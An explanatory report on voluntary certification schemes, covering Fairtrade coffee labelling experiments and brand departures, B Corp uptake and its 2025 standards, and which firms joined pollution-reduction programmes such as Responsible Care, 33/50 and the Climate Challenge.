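Brands' purchases of certified coffee depend on whether the mark increases sales, and surveys are a poor guide to that because respondents can say they would pay more without having to do so. In one American survey from 2006, more than three quarters of coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee.

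Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested how shoppers responded to a Fair Trade label in 26 stores of a large New England grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, both sold from bulk bins. Half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins. The other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the coffee supplier's brand name, to control for the attention any new label might draw. After four weeks the stores swapped labels.

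The two coffees together sold about 10 percent more with the Fair Trade label. Only the label had changed; the coffees had been certified all along. Some of the extra sales seem to have come from neighbouring bins, since an uncertified dark French roast, the closest substitute, sold 9 percent less.

In a second experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues raised the prices of both coffees by a dollar and put up signs linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast held steady, though the estimate is imprecise and allows for a drop of around 12 percent. Even that drop would be small compared with the effect of the chain's past promotions, in which taking a dollar off a bulk coffee for a week had changed its sales far more. The comparison is rough, since those were price cuts and some shoppers may have stocked up. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by 30 percent. Many of its buyers apparently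 switched to a Colombian coffee, the only one still at $10.99, which sold 16 percent more.

So some shoppers will pay extra for the label, while others like it only if it's free. A brand can still sell to the second group, because the label can add very little to its costs. The Fair Trade premium at the time was 10 cents a pound, about a tenth of the price rise in the experiment, and the chain in the experiment had never charged extra for its certified coffees. In Germany, 2025 sales of €3.1 billion generated €41.7 million in premiums, or 1.3 percent of what shoppers spent.

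The participation condition has other terms that may explain the brands' reluctance. A brand pays for the licence and separate purchasing on top of the premium. In a slump like that of 2001, it would also have paid about twice as much for its beans as competitors buying at the market price. Some of the sales gain came from customers switching from neighbouring bins, so the gain would shrink if every bin had the label. New Englanders buying coffee at $11 a pound may also be unusually keen on Fair Trade, so a maker of cheap instant coffee couldn't count on the same 10 percent.

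### Brands that left

A brand can drop one label and still tell shoppers that it treats growers well, by using a competing label or its own. Two British cases drew the most attention.

In May 2017 Sainsbury's, a supermarket chain and then the world's largest retailer of Fairtrade goods, announced that its own-brand teas would drop the Fairtrade mark and carry the words "Fairly Traded" instead, in a trial of the company's own standard. Sainsbury's argued that it could support growers better by working with them directly over the long term, including on adapting to climate change. It promised to keep paying a minimum price and a premium, but growers would no longer receive the premium to spend as they voted. They would have to apply for the money to a foundation that Sainsbury's had set up. The Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the mark in Britain, declined to take part because growers would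 lose control of the premium, and African tea growers protested for the same reason.

In 2020 Nestlé announced that it would stop buying Fairtrade cocoa and sugar for KitKat, which had carried the Fairtrade mark in Britain and Ireland for ten years. It switched to cocoa certified by the Rainforest Alliance, an environmental organisation whose label it already used on other chocolate, and said it wanted a single scheme for its cocoa. Fairtrade replied that the growers would lose a premium they controlled and a minimum price, which the Rainforest Alliance doesn't set.

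Sainsbury's wanted more say over the money, and Nestlé wanted less duplication. In both cases the surplus of certified crops weakened the growers' bargaining power. A tea or cocoa cooperative that loses a Fairtrade customer must compete with others that also have unsold certified stock, whereas the brand can easily find suppliers under another label. The surplus is most extreme in tea, where 95 percent of the certified crop was not sold as Fairtrade in 2024.

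Other labels are plentiful. *The State of Sustainable Markets 2024* (2024), from the organic farming research institute FiBL, reports that growers had certified more than a fifth of the world's coffee and cocoa land under at least one standard. The Rainforest Alliance alone covered 5.2 million hectares, against 2.9 million for Fairtrade in 2024. In the United States, Fair Trade USA left the international system, saying it aimed to reach millions more farmers and workers. It is now the country's biggest fair trade certifier by sales volume, according to FWP's *Fair Trade Certification in 2022* (2023).

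De Janvry and colleagues see competition between labels as an obstacle to reducing oversupply by tightening Fairtrade's entry rules. Stricter rules would let each member sell more, but they would shut out poor growers who deserve help as much as those inside, and a new label could sign those growers up. Other labels face the same problem. International Business Times' *Farmers question value of responsible coffees* describes a Guatemalan cooperative, Chanmagua, that certified only 15 of its members with the Rainforest Alliance because finding buyers for everyone's coffee would have been too hard.

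### Since the departures

Fairtrade has kept growing in some rich countries while its producer base has shrunk. German sales rose 8.8 percent to a record in 2025, partly because raw material prices were high. Canadian sales generated a record US$10 million in premiums the same year, and coffee brands with Fairtrade products grew there while the wider coffee market declined (Retail Insider, *Fairtrade Canada reports record US$10 million in producer premiums*, 2026). But the number of certified producer organisations fell from 1,930 in 2021 to 1,824 in 2024. Worldwide premiums fell from €222.8 million in 2022 (Fairtrade International, *Fairtrade Scope and Benefits*) to €201.6 million in 2024. Producers surveyed for Fairtrade International's *Latest Fairtrade monitoring report shows €201.6 million in Fairtrade Premium* (2026) named limited market access and climate change as their biggest problems.

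Sainsbury's never left completely. Fairtrade International's *Fairness first* lists it among five retailers that had committed by 2025 to buy Fairtrade bananas at prices that let plantations pay a living wage. Fifteen companies were paying a comparable price for cocoa, based on what a farming household needs to live on. They bought nearly 32,000 tonnes at that price in the 2024/25 season, equal to about a tenth of a year's Fairtrade cocoa sales. Lidl is switching its own-brand chocolate bars to Fairtrade in five countries. These companies are adding payments on top of the mark, which suggests the mark alone no longer sets them apart as much as they would like.

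The cocoa market may soon provide another test of the free-entry argument. Prices fell 43 percent in 2025, and Fairtrade raised its minimum price and premium for 2026. If the market price stays below the new minimum, more growers will want to certify and brands will have more reason not to buy Fairtrade cocoa. The share of certified cocoa sold as Fairtrade, now 47 percent, should then fall.

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has barred companies from putting a sustainability label on a product unless the label is based on an independently checked certification scheme or comes from a public authority. A supermarket in the EU can still run its own standard, but it needs outside checks, which removes part of the saving. Fairtrade is also rewriting its standards, partly so that growers who hold other certificates don't have to prove the same things twice, and plans to publish them in 2027.

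### What to infer from an unlabelled bag

According to the unravelling argument, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. This reasoning works when the person with the good news decides whether to disclose it, but a coffee grower who has passed the Fairtrade audit has no say over what a roaster prints on the bag.

A missing Fairtrade mark reveals little about who grew the coffee. In 2024, certified producers grew about 5 percent of the world's coffee and about 3.7 percent of the coffee not sold as Fairtrade. The absence of a mark therefore lowers the chance that certified producers grew the coffee only from roughly 1 in 20 to 1 in 27. In Guatemala, some of the unlabelled coffee came from the same sacks as the labelled coffee.

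An unlabelled bag is better evidence of what the buyer paid for those particular beans. It usually means nobody paid the Fairtrade premium on them, though a roaster who deals directly with a farm may have paid more. How much the grower missed depends on the year. When coffee sells well above the Fairtrade minimum price, the grower misses only the premium of 20 cents a pound. In 2001, the grower missed about 60 cents a pound on coffee that sold for about 60 cents.

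## B Corp: broad assessment, small share of firms

Fairtrade certifies one crop at a time, so Nestlé could put the mark on KitKat without changing how it made its other products. B Corp certification covers a whole company, including how it pays its staff, what it emits and whose interests its directors have to consider. B Lab, an American nonprofit, has issued the certificate since 2007. By June 2026 more than 10,800 companies in 102 countries were certified, according to Pioneers Post's *Ricola and Rituals among first B Corps certified under new standards* (2026). That is a tiny share of the companies that could apply, and less than 4 percent of the number that use B Lab's free assessment tool.

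### A certificate and a legal form

In 2005 Jay Coen Gilbert and Bart Houlahan, who later co-founded B Lab, sold their clothing company AND1. The new owners dismantled its fair-labour practices and community commitments, which nothing in the company's legal structure protected, as McGraw Hill's *The Benefit Corporation Movement at 20* recounts. B Lab has since campaigned for laws creating the *benefit corporation*, a legal form whose directors may weigh the interests of workers, customers and communities alongside those of shareholders. B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026) counts 51 jurisdictions with such laws.

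A company can become a benefit corporation without any outside check of its conduct. To become a certified B Corp, it must pass B Lab's assessment and write into its governing documents a duty to consider other stakeholders as well as shareholders. Many companies meet the second requirement by becoming benefit corporations.

In the United States, the benefit corporation, a legal form, is more popular than B Corp certification. In the doctoral thesis *Losing Their Religion*, Cao (2020) counted about 5,400 benefit corporations there in July 2020 and 1,280 B Corps, with some companies in both groups. Founders can choose the legal form when they register a company, at little extra cost, whereas certification takes money and months of work.

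*Hidden Badge of Honor* (Gehman and Grimes, 2017) puts the annual certification fee at $500 to $50,000 or more, depending on sales. For Britain, Raconteur reported £1,000 to £50,000. For a small firm, staff time is probably the larger burden. The old assessment had nearly 200 questions, and B Lab asked for supporting documents. The law firm Linklaters, in *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*, put the process at a minimum of six months to a year. B2B News, a New Zealand trade site, advises applicants to allow 18 to 24 months.

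A sole owner can easily change the company's documents, but a listed company usually has to win a shareholder vote. Cao cites the online marketplace Etsy as a company that dropped its certificate because of the legal hurdles.

### Firms that took the test and stopped

Any business in any country can apply, unless it works in one of a few excluded industries. Britain has the most B Corps, just over 3,000, or about 0.2 percent of its roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees. Most of those businesses could not have passed straight away, since B2B News gives a median score of 50.9 for ordinary businesses under the old assessment, when the pass mark was 80. If one in ten could have passed, uptake among that group would be about 2 percent.

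Companies that use the assessment tool are a better denominator, because they have all heard of the scheme. B Lab says around 300,000 companies use it, so the 10,800 certified companies equal 3.6 percent of users. Gehman and Grimes report that in 2015 B Lab had assessed over 16,000 businesses and certified over 1,700, or about 11 percent. The two totals may define a user differently, and many companies use the tool for internal management and never intend to apply for certification.

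*Positively Deviant* (Grimes, Gehman and Cao, 2017) uses records from B Lab on 1,251 American companies that took the assessment between 2011 and 2013. Of these, 232 scored below the pass mark of 80 and could not certify. About 600 certified. The remaining companies, around 420 or 41 percent of those that passed, did not certify.

These companies had already done much of the work. They still faced the fee, the legal change and B Lab's review of their evidence, and evidently judged that the certificate wasn't worth it. Some may have certified after the data ended, and a review might have lowered some scores below 80, so 41 percent is probably somewhat too high.

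### Who joins

Most companies in the sample were sympathetic to B Corp's aims before they sought certification. B Lab classed only about 10 percent of them as ordinary businesses with no explicit social or environmental mission. In the 49 interviews that Gehman and Grimes analysed, founders and executives most often said they had certified because the certificate matched what the company already stood for. One investment firm said it had been "a B Corp long before there was a name for it." Self-selection therefore explains much of the difference between B Corps and other firms, although quite a few interviewees said the assessment had also led them to improve.

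Women owned about 14 percent of the companies that Grimes and colleagues studied. These companies were more likely than others to reach 80 points and, having reached it, more likely to certify. The direction of the second difference is well supported, but the reported ratio of 3.65 is too high to be right as an average. Even if every woman-owned company had passed and certified, about half of the other passing companies would have certified too, so the ratio could not have been much above two. The error comes from applying a conversion meant for logit statistical models to results from a probit model.

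The certification gap between woman-owned and other companies was wider in regions and industries with few B Corps and weak sustainability norms. Grimes and colleagues infer that these owners certified to affirm values that set them apart. If they had mainly wanted to look respectable, the certificate should have appealed to them most where it was already common.

Benefit corporations were no more likely than other companies to reach 80 points, but those that did were more likely to certify. One likely reason is that they had already made the legal change, so they had less left to do to join.

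Certification also varies by location and industry. Of the 526 American B Corps in Gehman and Grimes's study, about 40 percent were in the West and 16 percent were in the South, where more than a third of Americans live. About half were in services.

### Certified but quiet

Some companies go through certification and then hardly mention it. One executive told Gehman and Grimes, "I'm not sure our clients know that we are a B Corp." To find out how common this was, they wrote software that crawled the 526 companies' websites, about 650,000 pages, and counted B Corp phrases and logos within two clicks of the home page. The average site had 155 phrases, but some had none and one had 4,929.

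Companies mentioned the certificate more often when the listed companies in their state or industry had worse records on issues like pollution and product safety. This pattern was stronger where there were more B Corps nearby, presumably because more people there recognised the name. An office-supplies seller said that being a B Corp gave it something interesting to lead with in a dull trade. In places where many people care about sustainability, companies felt that the certificate didn't make them stand out.

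These local conditions predicted how often a company mentioned the certificate, but not whether the company mentioned it at all. The study therefore explains why some companies rarely mention it better than why others never do. A shopper who sees no B Corp logo on a company's website cannot conclude that the company isn't certified.

### Whether certification pays

*The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth* (Parker, Branzei and colleagues, 2019) found that companies' growth slowed in the short term after certification. The study compared newly certified companies with companies that certified a year later, which removes some of the self-selection because both groups chose to certify. A short slowdown would be expected if managers spend months on paperwork before any gain in reputation, so the result doesn't show that certification is a bad investment over five or ten years.

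B Lab Europe reached a more favorable conclusion. It looked at 228 companies that had certified at least twice, out of 1,190 in its community, and called them economically resilient. But companies that failed or found the certificate a waste of money would have left before certifying again, so the sample excludes them.

Consumer recognition of the B Corp label is growing, but there is less evidence that it affects what people buy. B Lab U.S. & Canada's *20 Years of the B Corp Movement, Part Two* (2026) reports a survey in which 40 percent of respondents said they knew what the certification was, and trust in it had risen from 44 to 50 percent in a year. Beckett's *How valuable is your B Corp status in an age of cynicism?* cites a survey by the research firm Vypr in which only 4 percent of consumers who knew the label actively looked for B Corp brands.

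### Few large companies and few technology companies

The American B Corps in Gehman and Grimes's study had 29 employees on average, and the largest had 1,200. Some multinationals joined later. Raconteur's *Has the B Corp movement got too big* counted 90 of them among more than 6,000 B Corps in 2023, or about 1.5 percent. Those companies employed almost a third of all B Corp employees.

Natura, a Brazilian cosmetics company, was the first publicly traded B Corp. Danone, the French food group, took a decade to certify all its businesses. A large group has more sites and suppliers to document, and its shareholders may object to its directors owing a duty to anyone else. It can instead certify a single subsidiary, as Nestlé did with its coffee brand Nespresso.

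Technology is among the least represented sectors. McGraw Hill attributes this to pressure to grow fast, investors' expectations and governance that puts speed first. It adds that many technology firms overlook the social and environmental effects of digital systems. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them the way Grimes and colleagues tested the effect of ownership.

### From one total to seven minimums

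Nespresso's certification in 2022 angered many B Corps because critics had serious concerns about human rights at the company. Thirty B Corps signed an open letter urging B Lab to make the process stricter. Under the rules at the time, a company needed 80 out of 200 points across five areas and could offset a poor score in one area with a good score in another. B Lab replaced those rules in April 2025.

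| | Old rules | 2025 standards |
|---|---|---|
| To pass | 80 of 200 points in total | Minimum requirements on each of seven topics |
| Who checks | B Lab reviews the company's own answers | An outside auditor that B Lab has approved |
| After certifying | A new assessment every three years (every two until 2018) | Further requirements at years three and five |
| Excluded industries | No "material" involvement | Less than 1 percent of revenue |

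The seven topics are governance, fair work, diversity and inclusion, human rights, climate, the wider environment, and government affairs, which includes lobbying and tax. Requirements depend on company size. For example, a multinational needs verified science-based emissions targets, while a small firm can measure its emissions and plan credible cuts, according to B Lab U.S. & Canada. Companies in some countries can opt out of 10 to 15 percent of the detailed requirements.

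The excluded industries are fossil fuel production, gambling, pornography, prisons, tobacco and weapons. The limit also covers firms that sell tailored services to these industries. For example, an advertising agency that earns 2 percent of its revenue from a casino's campaigns is ineligible, even if it treats its staff well.

### Companies at exactly 80 points

Some companies seem to have collected points under the old rules only until they reached the pass mark of 80. More than 60 British B Corps scored exactly 80, and hundreds more scored just above it, according to an analysis of the public database cited by B2B News. B Lab publishes scores to a tenth of a point, so if all 3,000 British B Corps had been spread evenly between 80 and 90, about 30 would have scored exactly 80.

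The companies most at risk of losing the certificate are those with an expensive gap in one area, which the published total does not show. A company that scored 80 with modest results everywhere may need only small changes, while one that scored 110 with no climate plan has to produce one. Companies that passed with no points to spare are therefore not necessarily the most likely to lose the certificate.

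### Leaving because the standard is too low

Some companies left because they thought the old rules were too easy. The American soap maker Dr. Bronner's dropped its certification in 2025. *Raising The Bar*, an agency's blog post, reports that Dr. Bronner's and the British pet food brand Scrumbles chose not to renew amid concerns that the certification had been compromised and diluted. Scrumbles's co-founder, Aneisha Soobroyen, wrote that companies "with questionable ethics" had gained certification, according to Footprint's *Under fire B Corp responds with new standards*. The founder of the chocolate company Love Cocoa replied that his company would probably leave too.

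B Lab responded to such criticism mainly with the new standards, although it had begun consulting on them in December 2020, before it certified Nespresso. B Lab U.S. & Canada explained that the logo depends on trust, which takes a long time to build and can be lost quickly.

The complaint about dilution reflects an old division among members. Fox School of Business' *The fight over CSR* describes a study of nearly 500 early B Corps, which found that some had joined to change how all businesses operate and others to prove that they were the ones who really cared. Certifying a multinational helps with the first aim but undermines the second. Consistent with this, Cao's study of all 2,026 American companies that certified between 2007 and 2019 found that companies were more likely to leave if their state or industry had many B Corps, perhaps because the certificate no longer set them apart.

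Cao also found that smaller companies were more likely to leave, which suggests that renewal is a burden for them. Other companies no longer need the certificate. SmartBrief's *To B Corp or not to B Corp is a real question* quotes the head of Accompany Creative, a marketing agency, as saying that it had "evolved beyond needing the label." A departure therefore doesn't show whether the standard is too strict or too lax unless the company gives its reason.

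Raising the standard can lead some members to leave and others to return. Suppose three companies face the following invented figures, in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Soap maker | Café chain | Design agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules: value of the mark | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Old rules: fee and paperwork | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Old rules: net** | **−5** | **+15** | **+15** |
| New rules: value of the mark | 35 | 40 | 40 |
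| New rules: fee, paperwork and audit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| New rules: changes to conduct | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| **New rules: net** | **+15** | **+10** | **−20** |

The soap maker's customers know a lot about ethical labels and think little of the old one, so the company stays out until the rules change. The design agency then leaves because complying would be too expensive. The scheme has two members both before and after the change, but they are better companies on average afterward.

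This outcome happens only if customers notice that the standard has risen. If the mark's value stays the same, the soap maker loses 10 under the new rules, the café chain breaks even and the agency loses 30, so no member has a reason to stay. B Lab therefore has to explain the new standards to customers as well as enforce them.

### Membership since the new standards

The number of B Corps grew by about 12 percent in the 14 months to June 2026, from the 9,600 that Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification of businesses* reported in April 2025.

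But few of these companies have met the new standards. First-time applicants could apply under the old rules until February 2026, according to *B Corp v2.1 Updates*, and some may have hurried to do so. Existing members due to renew in 2026 received an extra 12 months. In June 2026, B Lab announced the first nine companies to pass, all of them already B Corps, including the Swiss sweet maker Ricola and the Dutch cosmetics brand Rituals. In September, B Lab UK's *First UK companies certify as B Corps under B Lab’s most ambitious* (2026) listed 20 British companies, including the fashion brand Mulberry and one of the first nine. Together the two lists name 28 companies.

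European law gives some members a strong reason to renew. Linklaters reports that B Lab judged its old standards did not satisfy the EU's new rules on sustainability labels. A company that wants to show the B Corp logo to EU consumers has therefore needed a certificate under the new standards since 27 September 2026. A company that sells only in New Zealand or the United States can wait for its renewal date.

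Net growth would also be a poor measure of the effect, because many B Corps left even when the rules were stable. Cao found that 34 percent of those listed in April 2014 were no longer listed by January 2017, a loss of about 14 percent a year, though new members more than replaced them. Some had presumably closed or merged. The renewal rate in 2027, when the first large group of members has to renew under the new standards, will be a better measure. If it is clearly lower than in earlier years, the stricter rules will be the likely cause.

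## Responsible Care, ISO 14001 and web privacy seals: which organisations joined

B Lab assesses only the companies that ask it to, so it is hard to tell how B Corps compare with businesses that never applied. Environmental schemes are easier to study because American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the EPA since 1987, whether or not they belong to a scheme. Researchers have used these reports, which are published in the Toxics Release Inventory, to compare members with non-members. They generally find that big firms under pressure from regulators are the most likely to join, but they disagree about whether joiners were cleaner or dirtier than the firms that stayed out.

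### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent in 1980. Industry polls found that people who lived far from a chemical plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation. In October 1989 the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

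The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it did not require any particular level of performance. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but in the first decade it never did.

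King and Lenox's influential study of Responsible Care, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms, or about 9 percent, were members in 1990, and 160 were members by 1996. But members owned about a third of the plants, and by 2002 they accounted for about 80 percent of the industry's production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

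King and Lenox weighted each plant's chemical emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level predicted from the plant's size and line of business. A plant counted as dirty if it emitted more than predicted, so size alone did not make a plant count as dirty. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. A company the size of DuPont suffers so much from the industry's bad reputation that it may gain from improving it even if smaller rivals do nothing. Firms with dirtier plants than their competitors and firms in dirtier branches of the industry were also more likely to be members. They had more to learn from other members and, after an accident, more use for the defence that they had followed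 accepted practice.

Two things make these data harder to interpret. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Firms also could not join the trade association without accepting the Responsible Care code, so some may have accepted it because they wanted the association's lobbying.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real difference. King and Lenox found no sign in either test that membership had sped up improvement.

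### Separating the code's effect from the choice to join

Responsible Care members might have improved slowly because their plants were harder to clean up. If so, comparing them with other firms would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this self-selection using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

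Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used *instruments*, which are factors that change a firm's likelihood of joining but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. One set came from the firm's other plants. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but a Dow plant in Louisiana has no new reason of its own to pollute less. If pollution in Louisiana still changes when Dow joins, Responsible Care is the likely cause.

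This method does not work for a firm with only one plant. The other instruments were therefore the firm's membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed and the rate of participation in its part of the industry.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase cancelled about four years of progress. One possible reason, which King and Lenox had already suggested, is that membership makes companies look alike, so a firm that joins faces less outside pressure and can put less effort into reducing pollution.

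The size of the increase is less certain than the lack of a reduction. The instruments based on other plants fail if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant, or moves production from one to the other. The working paper covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and only some versions of the analysis showed a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution per employee. It also indicated that firms that had more difficulty reducing pollution were more likely to join, which fits King and Lenox's finding about dirtier firms.

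### Outside auditors arrive

In 2002 the association replaced the old codes with a management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system. An audit should either deter firms that want to use the name without doing the required work or force them to improve.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant average effect on accidents. These results don't rule out small benefits, or benefits that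 appeared after 2010.

One plausible explanation is that auditors were checking management, and a company can have a sound procedure for tracking its emissions and still emit a great deal. The American Chemistry Council now puts nearly 1,200 member facilities through third-party audits, according to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), and reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. The report gives no figure for non-members, so the cut could match what the rest of the industry achieved.

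### Fines and inspections as reasons to join

A firm in trouble with a regulator has a reason to join that is unrelated to customers. In *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?*, Blackman and Guerrero (2012) studied about 59,000 Mexican facilities to see which certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. On average, a fine for breaking environmental rules roughly doubled a plant's chance of certifying, and the effect lasted three years.

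If one plant in 100 would have certified without a fine, doubling that chance would raise it to only two in 100. But the increase means that the standard attracted plants with something to fix. Blackman and Guerrero therefore conclude that ISO 14001 at least has the potential to reduce pollution, although attracting a dirty plant does not guarantee that it will become cleaner. Fines are also an imperfect sign of how dirty a plant is, since an equally dirty plant that no inspector visited would not have been fined.

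Larger plants were more likely to certify, as were plants that sold abroad or used imported inputs. A foreign customer can't easily inspect a factory in Mexico, so a certificate it recognises is especially useful. Some multinationals also require their suppliers to have one, as Ford did.

The EPA invited 10,167 firms to join its 33/50 programme by pledging cuts in 17 toxic chemicals, and 1,294 of them (12.7 percent) accepted, according to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008). These firms accounted for 58.8 percent of the releases of those chemicals in 1990.

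Innes and Sam examined 325 manufacturers that the EPA invited in 1991 and that published financial data. About half of them joined, which shows how much large listed companies differ from the invited firms as a whole.

| Before the programme | 165 joiners | 160 non-joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Average clean-air inspections, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| Share that had faced enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
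| Average number of toxic waste sites the firm might have to help clean up | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Average releases of the 17 chemicals, weighted by toxicity (million pounds) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Share selling goods directly to consumers | 66% | 63% |

The joiners released almost eight times as much as the other firms, largely because they were bigger. They had almost seven times as many employees, so their releases per employee were only about 12 percent higher. After adjusting for size, emissions and other factors, Innes and Sam still found that an earlier enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. Selling to consumers made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that firms joined to attract environmentally conscious shoppers.

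Joining seems to have led regulators to treat firms more leniently. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 it had reduced inspections of a firm's plants by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the chance of enforcement action by 44 percent. These effects are larger than the raw change in inspection rates because they allow for differences between the firms. The EPA had said it would treat everyone alike, so firms must have either guessed that joining would help or gained a benefit they didn't expect. Heavily inspected firms were keener to join, which makes it more likely that they guessed.

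Researchers still disagree about whether 33/50 reduced pollution. Innes and Sam credit it with cuts equal to more than 45 percent of the joiners' average 1990 emissions. They also dispute the charge that firms joined to take credit for old reductions, because joiners had cut releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-joiners. But they find that at least 70 percent of the programme's effect came in its first full year. Factories often need longer than that to plan and install new equipment, so some of the work behind these cuts may have begun before the firms signed.

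In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, and compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. Facilities with larger total emissions were more likely to commit, but committing did not lower their releases of the 17 chemicals. This is good evidence that a facility's own promise added little. It doesn't settle whether the parent company's promise mattered, because a company that joined could have cut emissions at all its plants, including those used for comparison.

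### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

A utility that signs a voluntary agreement while the rules are under negotiation may have different motives from one that signs three years later. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) tested this with the Climate Challenge, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry. The industry hoped to show it could reduce greenhouse gas emissions without new laws. Each utility chose its own target for 2000, reported its own progress and could leave without penalty.

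The study covered 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 signed at a ceremony in March 1995 attended by Vice President Al Gore, 21 signed later and 49 never signed. Uptake in this group was 63 percent.

Early joiners were more likely to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They tended to belong to the industry's trade association and to be among the four biggest electricity sellers in their state. They had invested more in air pollution controls. The Department of Energy had suggested that it might credit recorded emissions cuts against future legal limits, which gave utilities that had already started cutting emissions a reason to sign quickly.

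Late joiners faced no more political pressure than utilities that never signed, and had invested less in pollution controls. By then, staying out had begun to attract criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A utility with a poor record could avoid that criticism by signing, and it risked little because the programme had no penalties.

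Only early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members. When early and late joiners were combined, the difference disappeared. The size of the early joiners' cut is unclear. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1 percent, but in their worked example a typical utility's emissions fall 70 percent, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. Few utilities could cut emissions that much in four years without replacing most of their coal plants.

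The finding about late joiners is also tentative, because there were only 21 of them and a modest cut could have gone undetected. It justifies checking how late signatories behave elsewhere, including AI companies that signed government commitments after the first round, but not assuming that they signed for show.

### Why some studies find cleaner joiners and others dirtier ones

Larger firms are more likely to join each of these pollution schemes. They can spread the cost of paperwork over more sales, and regulators and campaigners are more likely to be watching them. Because large firms tend to join, a scheme can have few members and still cover most of an industry's pollution.

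| Scheme | Share of firms that joined | Share of activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 9% of chemical firms (1990) | About 80% of production (2002) |
| 33/50 | 12.7% of invited firms | 58.8% of 1990 releases of the 17 chemicals |
| Climate Challenge | About half of investor-owned utilities | About 60% of the electricity industry's 1990 output and carbon emissions |

Pressure from regulators or legislators predicted joining in Mexico, in 33/50 and among early joiners of the Climate Challenge. Visibility predicted joining among chemical firms and utilities, as did exporting in Mexico. The evidence on consumers is mixed. Innes and Sam found no effect in 33/50, but *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Videras and Alberini, 2000) found that makers of consumer goods were more likely to join WasteWise, an EPA programme to reduce office waste and packaging.

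Videras and Alberini also help explain the conflict over whether cleaner or dirtier firms join. They followed 218 large manufacturers and found that 56 percent joined 33/50, 34 percent joined WasteWise and 31 percent joined Green Lights, which promoted efficient lighting. A worse environmental record increased a firm's likelihood of joining only when the programme dealt with heavily regulated pollutants, as 33/50 did. Firms linked to more toxic waste sites were less likely to join WasteWise. A company in trouble over toxic waste might benefit from a pledge on toxic chemicals but would gain little from recycling office paper.

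The cost of meeting a scheme's standard also affects who joins, but a low cost can attract opposite kinds of firm. The utilities that joined Climate Challenge early had already paid for pollution controls, so meeting a target cost them little, while joining cost later participants little because nobody made them meet a target.

Researchers also measure pollution in different ways. A big company usually emits more in total than a small one, even if its factories are cleaner. King and Lenox compared each plant with others of its size and type, so their finding is stronger evidence that dirtier firms join than a comparison of total emissions would be. Fines and inspections reflect a firm's relations with regulators as well as its pollution.

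A scheme that aims to reduce pollution needs dirtier organisations to join, provided that they improve afterwards. They do more harm to a scheme whose mark is supposed to help the public decide whom to trust.

### TRUSTe and the less trustworthy websites

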